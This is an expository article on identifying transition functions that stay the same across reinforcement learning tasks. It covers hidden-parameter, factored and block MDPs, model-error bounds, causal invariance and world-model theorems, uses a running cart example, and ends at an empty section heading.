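# Identifying transition functions that stay the same across reinforcement learning tasks, and using them for transfer

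## Tasks, transition functions and what invariance means

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each possible new state. Transfer means using what an agent learned in earlier tasks to do better in later ones, which requires the tasks to have something in common. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a 2014 symposium paper by Konidaris and Doshi-Velez, treats "what makes two tasks related?" as the core question of the subject and gives the example of a baseball player who picks up an unfamiliar bat. The way weight and length affect a swing stays the same, even though this bat's weight and length are new to the player.

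More precisely, an invariant transition function is one that, given the right inputs, is the same in every task of a stated family. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which inputs are right and which tasks belong to the family.

### Markov decision processes and families of tasks

The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts are a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s'|s,a), a reward function R(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. If anything else matters, it belongs in the state. The agent's own part is a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t adds up the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

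Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17.

Leaving rewards aside, the probability of a whole trajectory of states and actions is a product:

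p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

After the starting state, the factors alternate between the agent's choices (π) and the environment's responses (T). A claim that the dynamics are invariant is only about the T factors.

A family of tasks is a collection of such problems that differ in a task parameter θ, often called the context. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), θ can be a random seed, an ID number or a vector of physical quantities. Under the survey's definition, θ is fixed within an episode and can affect the transitions, the reward, the starting states and the observations, but not the set of actions.

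Consider a cart on a track. Its state is its velocity v, the action is a push a between −1 and 1, and its mass is m. At each step

v' = 0.95v + 0.1a/m + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², and the factor 0.95 stands for drag, which for simplicity is the same whatever the mass. In one task m = 1 and in another m = 2. Starting from v = 1 with a full push, the light cart has an expected next velocity of 1.05 and the heavy cart 1.00. As a function of velocity and push, then, the rule differs between the tasks: T₁(v'|v,a) is not T₂(v'|v,a). As a function of velocity, push and mass there is only one rule, a Gaussian with mean 0.95v + 0.1a/m and variance σ², and it covers both carts. Whether the dynamics are invariant depends on whether m counts as an input.

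### Four senses of invariance

According to *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field has no common, concise language for describing how tasks may differ under a given transfer method, and working out a particular paper's setting can take considerable effort. Most work fits one of four settings, each with its own formalism.

In the strictest of them the whole transition function is identical across tasks:

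Tᵢ(s'|s,a) = Tⱼ(s'|s,a) for all tasks i and j, all states and all actions.

Some tasks share a transition function and differ only in the reward, and perhaps the starting state. For example, two carts of mass 1 could be rewarded for holding different speeds, one for 0.5 and the other for 1.5. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, describe an agent crossing an empty grid towards a goal on its right. Moving the goal to the left reverses which moves lead to reward, but each move still has the same effect. *World Action Planner* (2026) defines the same structure formally, with states, actions and transition probabilities shared by every task and only the reward function indexed by task.

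Papers in this setting usually call it a contextual MDP, but the term is much broader. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), motivated by a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender or device. A contextual MDP is a function that maps each context c to an MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. They describe it as "simply a set of models sharing the same state and action space", so the dynamics need not be shared. Their algorithms assume that rewards and starting states stay fixed while transitions vary with a context the agent cannot see, which is the reverse of the grid example. The term is still used broadly in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), where the context may affect the dynamics, the reward or both. Readers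 therefore have to check which components depend on c.

The cart with two masses fits a looser condition. Here the tasks have different dynamics, but all of them come from one function with a varying input:

Tᵢ(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,a,θᵢ).

For the cart, θ is m. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013; conference version 2016) proposed the formalism, called the hidden-parameter MDP. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set Θ of possible parameters and a probability distribution over them. θ is drawn once, at the start of a task, and the agent does not see it. The model is therefore a special case of the partially observable MDP, in which an agent gets only indirect evidence about the state, with two extra conditions. First, once θ is given, nothing else is hidden, so each task taken alone is an ordinary MDP that an agent can solve without considering the rest of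 the family. Second, θ stays constant throughout the task, which makes it far easier to infer than a hidden state that changes.

Konidaris and Doshi-Velez noted in 2014 that the model had already appeared under several names, and traced instances of it back to work by Fern and Tadepalli in 2010. The model also describes much of what researchers test. CARL, a benchmark library built by Benjamins and colleagues, has 145 adjustable features, such as gravity, friction and mass. About 99% of them affect the dynamics, and only 4% affect the reward.

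Sometimes only parts of the transition function carry over. To see this in the cart, give it a position x as well as a velocity, with x' = x + 0.1v. The mass has no place in that equation. A heavy cart and a light cart at the same speed cover the same distance in the next step, so the mechanism for position is common to both tasks while the mechanism for velocity (as a function of v and a) is not. The formalism that makes such statements possible is the factored MDP, in which the state consists of several variables and the transition function is a product with one factor for each:

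T(s'|s,a) = P₁(s'₁|pa₁,a) · P₂(s'₂|pa₂,a) · … · Pₙ(s'ₙ|paₙ,a).

Here paᵢ, the parents of variable i, are the current variables that directly influence its next value. For the cart, the parents of x' are x and v, and the only parent of v' besides the action is v. Partial invariance means that some of the Pᵢ are the same in every task. A still weaker version requires only the same graph of influences, so each variable keeps its parents but the strength of their influence can vary. Both carts satisfy this version because a push affects velocity in each, though by different amounts.

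Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, credit the factored representation to Boutilier and colleagues (1995), and the type of graph it uses, the dynamic Bayesian network, to Dean and Kanazawa (1989). The representation was originally meant for compact planning within one large problem, not for transfer, but their main example shows how a change can stay local. An administrator looks after a ring of computers, each of which is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Rebooting machine i changes only that machine's mechanism, so that it will be working at the next step with probability 1. If each action is treated as a separate task, the example becomes a family of tasks with partly shared mechanisms.

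In an experiment by Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, pooling data from different tasks barely reduced a model's accuracy where the tasks shared a mechanism, but reduced it much more where they did not. They used cartpole, a standard problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and varied the pole's mass and length. In the simulator's equations, the next cart position and the next pole angle do not depend on mass or length, but the two velocities do. A regression that treated all the tasks as one predicted changes in position about as well as a model with task-specific weights (mean squared errors of 4.8 and 4.7 millionths). Its error was about three times the task-specific model's for changes in the cart's velocity, and about six times for changes in the pole's angular velocity.

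In robotics, a coarse form of invariance is easy to justify in advance, because the robot's body does not change when someone rearranges the room. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the state into a part for the robot's body, which has the same dynamics in every task, and a task-specific part that interacts only weakly with it.

The last of the four settings concerns agents that do not receive the state directly. Suppose that a camera films the cart's speedometer, in daylight in one task and under a yellow lamp in the other. The pictures differ, and so do the probabilities of one picture following another. Underneath, the velocity obeys a single rule. The formalism is the block MDP of Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, who gave a name to a model that several earlier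 papers had used without one. It has a finite set of latent states s, which the agent never sees, a latent transition function T(s'|s,a), and an emission function q(o|s) that gives the probability of each observation o. (Du and colleagues call the observation a "context", which has nothing to do with the context of a contextual MDP.) What separates it from the general partially observable case is the block condition: each observation can come from only one latent state. So there is a perfect decoder f with f(o) = s, and the dynamics of the observations follow from those of the latent states:

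P(o'|o,a) = q(o'|f(o')) · T(f(o')|f(o),a).

The condition is strict. A photograph of the cart without a speedometer reading does not meet it, because a still picture does not show speed. When a few recent observations and actions together determine the state, researchers commonly stack them into one large observation.

Du and colleagues defined the block MDP for a single environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a family of tasks that share the same latent states and latent T, while each task e has its own emission function qₑ. It also requires that if two tasks can produce the same observation, that observation comes from the same latent state in both. The daylight and lamplight cameras can meet this condition. It fails if a speedometer with no units on the dial shows metres per second in one task and kilometres per hour in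 the other, because a reading of 1 would mean two different speeds. Each task would still be a block MDP by itself, but no single decoder could work for both.

Their relaxed version is closer to real video because it lets the observation include spurious variables η, which do not affect the expected reward and may follow different dynamics in each task. For example, a fan in the background might turn quickly in one laboratory and slowly in the other. The transition function then splits into T(s'|s,a), which the tasks share, and pₑ(η'|s,η), which is specific to each task. A model of the whole image would have to change between tasks, even though a model of the cart would not.

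*Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) combines two of these settings in a model with latent states, an emission function and a latent transition function T(s'|s,a,θ) that depends on a task parameter θ. An example is two carts of different mass that the agent sees only through a camera. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) separates three of the unknowns in such a model: the latent state, the dynamics function and the variable that indicates the environment. Establishing whether data can determine the latent state does not establish whether they can determine the other two.

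### Relative to a family and to a choice of variables

Each of these properties depends on more than the transition function itself, and first on the family of tasks. The rule with mass as an input holds for every cart on the same track. If one cart is on ice, where the drag factor is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the rule is wrong for that task. Defining θ as the pair of mass and drag corrects it, but the rule fails again if another task has a headwind. A claim that the dynamics are invariant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, and data from a narrow family cannot establish invariance over a wider one.

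The choice of variables matters as much, and it extends to the actions. Let u = a/m be the push per unit of mass. The cart then follows v' = 0.95v + 0.1u + noise whatever its mass, and a family that needed a task parameter a moment ago has identical dynamics in the strictest sense. Nothing about the carts has changed. The mass has moved into the conversion from motor command to u, where the agent still has to deal with it. (It also limits which values of u are possible: the heavy cart cannot exceed 0.5.)

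The task parameter can also be written in more than one way. Using w = 1/m in place of m gives v' = 0.95v + 0.1aw + noise, a different formula for the same invariance, but some forms make tasks easier to compare. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues measure the distance between two tasks by the largest gap, over all states and actions, between their distributions of the next state. They measure this gap with a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with equal variance, it is the difference between the means, which for the cart is 0.1 · |a| · |1/m₁ − 1/m₂|. With a full push, this comes to 0.05 for masses 1 and 2, but only about 0.017 for masses 2 and 3. The distance is proportional to the difference in 1/m rather than the difference in mass, so 1/m is the more convenient parameter here. The same distance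 also makes invariance a matter of degree. For many purposes, an agent may treat two tasks at distance 0.001 as if their dynamics were identical.

There is also a cheap way to make any family whatever look invariant. Number the tasks 1 to K, let the number k be an input, and define

T(s'|s,a,k) = Tₖ(s'|s,a).

This single function is the same in every task, but it is only a lookup table containing K separate transition functions. It would exist even if task 1 were a cart and task 2 were a game of backgammon. Hallak and colleagues note that with a finite number of visible contexts and no further assumption, one can learn K different models. Treating the label as part of the state does not help, because it produces one large MDP made of chains with no path between them, and experience in one chain gives no information about another. The table also cannot predict the dynamics of a new task. If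 a third cart has mass 3, the table has no entry for label 3, whereas the formula with 0.1a/m gives the effect of a push as 0.033a.

The idea works only if we limit how θ can affect the dynamics. Konidaris and Doshi-Velez gave three conditions for transfer to be feasible: the hidden parameters are few, the dynamics vary smoothly with them, and the agent can either ignore them or identify them from transitions in the new task. A random seed does not meet the smoothness condition. Benjamins and colleagues note that a seed carries no semantic information about the task it generates, so the tasks from seeds 41 and 42 may be no more alike than those from seeds 41 and 9,000. More generally, Kirk and colleagues argue that a contextual MDP with no added structure almost certainly allows no guarantees about new contexts, since it is easy to construct families in which the training tasks don't help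 predict the others.

Smoothness alone is a weak constraint when there are many parameters. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) gives a lower bound on the data an agent needs if it assumes only smoothness, and this bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the context. This is a reason to assume more about the form of the dependence where possible. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris write the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of functions that all tasks share, with weights specific to each task. The cart fits this form exactly. Its expected change in velocity is −0.05v plus 0.1a times a weight, which is 1 for the light cart and 0.5 for the heavy one. The tasks differ only in this weight, so a third cart whose data no weight could fit would refute the claim, whereas no third cart could refute the lookup table because it rules out nothing.

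### Invariant distributions, policies and representations

Papers on transfer call several other things invariant, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence about the dynamics.

The distribution of states that an agent visits depends on the policy as well as on T, as the product formula for trajectories shows. An agent that always pushes right and one that always pushes left will see different velocities in the same cart. *OMPO* (2024) treats this case, a policy shift with stationary dynamics, separately from the case in which the dynamics shift as well. Different transition functions can also produce the same distribution of states. Under a constant push, the cart's velocity settles around 2a/m, so a push of 0.5 on the light cart and a push of 1 on the heavy cart both give an average of 1. The spread is also the same, since drag and noise are the same in the two tasks.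 In the long run the two velocity records therefore have identical distributions, and one cannot distinguish the carts by comparing visited states. One has to look at which state followed each state and action, which is why *OMPO* uses joint distributions over the state, the action and the next state.

Some methods that learn from an expert's behaviour assume that good agents visit similar states even when the dynamics differ. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a flaw in this assumption, which is that a change of dynamics can put some states out of reach. The light cart can hold a speed of 1.5 with a push of 0.75, but the heavy cart settles around speed 1 even at full push. Imitating an expert recorded on the light cart would therefore require the heavy cart to reach speeds it cannot. The paper's method imitates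 the expert only on states that remain accessible under all the dynamics in question.

A policy can also be invariant, meaning that it is optimal in every task. This neither implies shared dynamics nor follows from them. In the grid with the movable goal, the dynamics stay the same but the best action reverses when the goal moves. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris observe that changing the pole's mass and length in cartpole alters the dynamics but not the optimal policy, because the cart should always move left when the pole falls to the left. In another of their test problems, the acrobot (a double pendulum that the agent must swing up by its middle joint), small changes in mass can have a large effect on the policy. Benjamins and colleagues prove that if two tasks share a state in which their optimal actions conflict, no policy that depends only on the state can be optimal in both, so an optimal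 policy for the whole family is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input.

In their experiments, they trained one agent on 64 versions of CartPole with different pole lengths, without telling it the length. It completed around 40% fewer episodes than specialists that had each trained on a single length. This seems to conflict with the remark that one policy is optimal for all poles. The remark may be only roughly true, or a common policy may exist that training fails to find. The second explanation is consistent with theory. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that learning to act well across environments can be intractable in the worst case, even when the environments have highly similar transitions and rewards, also share an optimal policy, and are each easy to solve alone.

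Representations can also be called invariant, which causes confusion. A representation is a function that turns states or observations into features, and it is invariant if the features do not depend on the differences between tasks. Invariance alone does not make a representation useful, since a function that maps every state of every cart to zero is invariant. Invariance can even conflict with modelling the dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations, describes earlier methods that build a single abstraction by removing variation in bodies, observations or dynamics. For the two carts, that would mean discarding the mass. A hidden-parameter model keeps and uses the mass because it cannot predict the next velocity as accurately without it.

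A representation supports an invariant transition function only if its features predict their own next values by the same rule in every task. To be useful, the features must also preserve what matters for reward. Bisimulation is a strict form of both requirements. It groups two states together only when, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues use CartPole to illustrate why predicting the immediate reward is not enough. The cart's position and the pole's angle suffice for that, but predicting the return also requires the two velocities, since they determine the next position and angle. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) fits a task-independent function of state and action to the transition probabilities, then combines it with weights for each task to estimate how good an action is. It uses "task-invariant"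 for features of a transition function that the tasks share, whereas in the methods that *ConTraIRL* reviews, an invariant abstraction may leave out the dynamics.

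## Why a shared transition function helps transfer

Suppose two tasks have the same cart of mass 1 and the same starting state, but opposite rewards. The reward at each step is the velocity v in "go right" and −v in "go left". An agent that masters "go right" learns to push right with full force, which brings the cart to a speed of about 2 and earns about 2 per step. The same policy earns about −2 per step in "go left". Because the tasks share T, a given policy produces each trajectory with the same probability in both, but with opposite rewards. Its expected return in one task is therefore minus its expected return in the other, so the best policy for "go right" is the worst for "go left". An agent that pushed at random would earn about zero, so it would start better in "go left" than an agent using the expert's policy.

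The transition model, by contrast, transfers unchanged, because the rule v' = 0.95v + 0.1a + noise holds in both tasks. An agent that has learned this rule can work out, before taking a step in "go left", that a full push to the left leads to a velocity of −2 and a reward of 2 per step. As in the grid with the movable goal, the optimal policy changes even though the dynamics stay the same.

A value function is partly reusable. The value of always pushing right changes sign between the tasks, but it is still the value of a policy the agent should now abandon. Ranking actions by the negated values shows which action is best now, assuming the agent pushes right at every later step. Choosing the top-ranked action each time improves on the old policy but may not give the best one. Successor features, which store a policy's expected future in a form that suits many rewards, have the same limitation.

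### How model errors become value errors

In practice an agent has only an estimate T̂ of the transition function. The standard result on what its errors cost is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. Suppose that rewards are known and lie between 0 and Rmax, and that for every state and action the L1 distance between the two predictions is at most ε:

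Σ |T(s'|s,a) − T̂(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε, summing over next states s'.

With ε = 0.02, the two functions differ in where they put 1% of the probability. For the cart, the predicted mean velocity can then be off by about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation.

Let V be the value of some policy under T, V̂ its value under T̂, and Δ the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. A state's value is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves

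V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · E[ Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s') − Σ T̂(s'|s,a)V̂(s') ],

where E averages over the policy's actions. Adding and subtracting Σ T̂(s'|s,a)V(s') separates the error in the model from the error in later values:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · E[ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T̂(s'|s,a))V(s') + Σ T̂(s'|s,a)(V(s') − V̂(s')) ].

The sum that contains V − V̂ is an average of gaps, so its size is at most Δ. The sum that contains T − T̂ takes one more step. V lies between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ), and because T and T̂ each add up to 1, subtracting a constant from V leaves this sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, Rmax/(2(1−γ)), leaves numbers no larger than Rmax/(2(1−γ)) in size, so the sum is at most ε times that. Hence

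Δ ≤ γεRmax/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γεRmax/(2(1−γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the fact that an agent that lands in the wrong state can lose all future rewards, and the other from the fact that the model's prediction can be wrong again at every step.

When ε = 0.02 and Rmax = 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.9. The largest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is useful. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible value is 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

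Part of this is slack in the proof. The argument lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and then goes on counting. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, which leaves 37% after 100 steps. For Rmax = 1 and known rewards, their bound is

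1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

or 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. No better bound exists under these assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it. In the true environment, a state pays 1 per step forever. In the model, each step carries a 1% chance of falling into a state that pays nothing, which cuts the value at γ = 0.99 from 100 to 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how one trains the model, since the analysis has no slack left.

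An agent that plans in the model can lose up to twice this error, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. At γ = 0.99, the tight bound on this loss is 99.5 out of 100, so with a long horizon even a model that is 99% right at every step gives almost no worst-case guarantee.

The L1 distance also exaggerates small errors in nearly deterministic systems. If the cart had no noise, a prediction wrong by a millionth would put all the probability on the wrong velocity, and the distance would be 2, its maximum. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on block MDPs, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which depends on how far off a prediction is. With exact rewards, their bound is γLD/(1−γ), where D is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states, and L is the most that the policy's value can change per unit change in the state. Suppose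 γ = 0.9 and an agent in "go right" mistakes the heavy cart for the light one. Then D is 0.05. Under a constant push, one extra unit of starting velocity adds about 6.9 to the value, so the bound is 0.9 × 6.9 × 0.05/0.1, or about 3.1. This equals the actual difference in value, since full pushes from a standstill have a value of 6.2 on the light cart and 3.1 on the heavy one.

All these bounds use the largest error over every state and action, which is more than a given policy requires. In the university notes *Lecture 2b*, Zhang (2025) proves an exact formula for problems with a fixed number of steps. The gap in value equals the sum of the one-step errors at the states and actions the policy visits, each weighted by the values of the next states the model mispredicts. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a discounted version that averages the error over the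 states and actions the policy visits inside the model. In both cases, the model has to be accurate where the new policy goes, but even large errors elsewhere do not matter.

### New rewards, new states and changed mechanisms

Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that research on robustness to distribution shift typically has to make explicit assumptions about the type of shift. For transfer between reinforcement learning tasks, it helps to distinguish between a new reward, a new region of states and a changed mechanism, because the value of invariance differs in each case.

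Invariance helps most when only the reward changes. The agent needs no new data about the dynamics, only the new reward function and time to plan. The simulation lemma applies to every reward function, since the model error ε does not depend on the reward. If a model is within ε of the true dynamics everywhere, the lemma gives the same error bound for "go right", "go left" and "hold a speed of 0.5", provided that their rewards lie in the same range.

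A shared transition function does not make a fitted model accurate where it had no data, and a new reward usually sends the agent to new states. Suppose that the agent fits its model only to records of the expert policy in "go right". Every push in those records is +1, so every record satisfies v' = 0.95v + 0.1 + noise. A model in which the push adds 0.1a fits these records perfectly, but so does one in which the track slopes to the right and adds 0.1 whatever the push. For a full push to the left, the first model predicts 0.95v − 0.1 and the second predicts 0.95v + 0.1. A planner using the second model would find no action that makes the cart go left, so transfer would fail even though the real dynamics are identical in the two tasks.

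Unfamiliar velocities cause similar trouble. Starting from rest, the expert in "go right" reaches velocities from about 0 to 2, whereas "go left" requires velocities from 0 to −2. Zhang and colleagues bound a model's average error in a new environment by its error in the old one plus 2L times the Wasserstein distance between the two state distributions, where L now measures how sharply the dynamics vary with the state. For the cart, L is 0.95, and the distance is 4 once both agents have settled. The bound therefore allows an extra error of 7.6, although the velocities differ by only about 4. Smoothness alone is not enough to ensure accurate predictions at the new velocities. A model restricted to the right form, here a linear function of v and a, could extrapolate correctly, but its accuracy would depend on that restriction and not on the data.

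If ten tasks share a transition function T, their data can be pooled, because a transition recorded in any of them is a valid sample for all. Data from one task may therefore cover a region that is new in another. Pooling also reduces noise. In Zhang's lecture notes, the error bound for an estimated transition probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples for that state and action, so pooling equal numbers of samples from ten tasks makes the bound about 3.2 times smaller than using one task alone.

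When a mechanism changes, the old model is wrong for the new task, and an agent that fails to notice may plan badly, as with the misjudged mass. Partial invariance limits how much the agent has to relearn. For example, the cart's position still follows x' = x + 0.1v whatever the mass. If the agent also knows that mass enters only through 0.1a/m, it has only one number left to learn. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, it can estimate 1/m from 25 full pushes with a standard error of 0.1. In a factored model, the L1 error of the whole transition function is at most the sum of the errors of its factors, so a factor that carries over exactly adds nothing to that sum.

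The agent may not know which mechanism has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents possible changes as interventions on a factored state, and its agent keeps a joint probability distribution over states and domains. Over a finite horizon, the value function stays piecewise linear and convex in that distribution, so a standard family of planning methods for partially observable problems still applies.

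### Why mechanisms might stay the same

Transfer of this kind is useful mainly when a change in one part of a system leaves some factors of the transition function unchanged. Causal modelling gives a reason to expect this. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with an example from Judea Pearl in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, which together determine how slippery the pavement is. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its causes. If someone sets the sprinkler by hand, the factor linking it to the season is removed, and the factors for season, rain and slipperiness stay the same.

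Other factorisations describe the same data equally well but lack this property. One can write the distribution with slipperiness first and rain depending on it, and no passive observation would contradict it. This factorisation gives wrong answers only when someone intervenes, for example by drying the pavement.

The same contrast exists in the cart's records of velocity v, push a and next velocity v'. We can factor their joint distribution forwards, as p(v,a) · T(v'|v,a), or backwards, as p(v') · p(v,a|v'). If the agent always pushes right, a next velocity of 0 must have come from a velocity of about −0.1, give or take the noise, but if it always pushes left, the same next velocity came from about +0.1. The backward factor p(v,a|v') therefore depends on the policy. A new policy is an intervention on the action, and T stays the same under it because T describes how the environment responds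 to the action.

If a shift changes only a few mechanisms, an agent with the causal factorisation needs to update only those, so it should adapt faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) tests this on pairs of variables in which one causes the other. The causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause. This result supports the argument, but only for one kind of change in a very small system.

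The argument requires the model to include the common causes of its variables, since a hidden common cause can make a stable mechanism appear to change. It also requires that the shift change only particular mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues assume that each environment differs by an intervention on a single variable, and that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. The argument further requires that changing one mechanism does not change another, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

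Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that the system contains no agents. Suppose a supervisor lightens the cart's load whenever the track is icy. Ice then changes the mass as well as the drag, because the supervisor reacts to it, even without a separate intervention on the load. The assumption is therefore much safer for the mechanics of a robot arm than for a website whose visitors react to its design.

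Richens and Everitt mention shifts that are not naturally described as interventions, such as changes in the set of variables and selection bias. If a laboratory keeps only the runs in which the cart stayed below some speed, pushes lead to high speeds less often in the recorded data than in reality, even though no mechanism has changed. Kaddour and colleagues add that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the data at hand, and sometimes cannot be tested with any data. Independent mechanisms are therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a particular family of tasks.

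### What successful transfer implies about the agent

The argument so far is that a good model leads to good transfer. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved two theorems in the other direction, about what an agent must have learned if it succeeds.

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility in an environment of causally related variables. The environment shifts through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or the old value plus 3. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one of several interventions with stated probabilities. They prove that the optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility.

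The proof uses the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose that decision A is better by 3 units under one intervention, and decision B is better by 1 under another. A is the better choice for a mixture once the first intervention has a probability above 1/4, because 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. The probability at which the agent switches therefore gives the ratio of the two advantages, and enough such ratios determine the model. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow linearly with its regret while the regret is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. A companion theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts.

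The result relies on strong assumptions. Every variable has finitely many values, and the best decision must depend on the environment's distribution. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another and the agent cares only about the average. The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable, far more than any benchmark tests. It is also told which shift has occurred, but this strengthens the result, because an agent that copes with unknown shifts needs at least as much knowledge. The decision must not influence the variables that determine the utility, which excludes most of reinforcement learning, including the cart, whose pushes change its velocity. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025)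 extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

The theorem implies that if the causal direction between two variables cannot be determined from the training data, no method trained on those data alone can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. It does not show that training will produce an agent that achieves this, or that an agent that copes with three or four changes has a complete causal model.

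Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and alternatives between such sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, for all goals up to depth n. For any such agent with n > 1, one can compute from the policy alone an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

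|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The method estimates the probability P that action a in state s leads to s' by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent's first move commits it to one of them, and it must then try a in s a fixed number of times. One alternative succeeds if s' follows at most k times, and the other if it follows more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely alternative, so the value of k at which its choice switches indicates how often s' tends to follow. For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with n = 51 gives an estimate within 0.1. The relative error can be larger for rare transitions. For P = 0.01, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

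The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition function does not change over time. The agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically. Depth matters because, by a second theorem, one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

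*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly, if δ is below 1/2, and to agents that do not see the state. The extension to hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because its goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell, and after its first choice it does best by moving at random. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying dynamics.

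In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question the premise of uniform competence. They prove that if a deterministic agent responds only to the current state and its goal, and is not perfectly optimal, then for any δ below 1 it fails to meet the guarantee on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes n, but such an agent cannot supply ever more accurate models as n grows. Their alternative certifies one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, their error bound is 0.025, compared with 0.10 from the formula above. But the certificate takes the true probability as an input, so its use is to check how well an agent has learned dynamics that someone has already measured. Outside the certified transitions, the policy need not reveal the true dynamics,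 and an agent can succeed with a wrong model of parts it never relies on.

The 2025 theorem means that an agent able to pursue many deep goals in one environment already carries the information in T, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. Because it covers only one environment, it also does not show that the recovered T holds in another task.

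Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the cart's state includes both its velocity and the needle of its speedometer, which move together within each time step. The joint transition function is enough to plan for any goal while everything works, but it does not determine which of the two causes the other. If someone jams the needle at zero, an agent needs to know this to predict whether the cart will still move.

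## Collecting data that can reveal the shared dynamics

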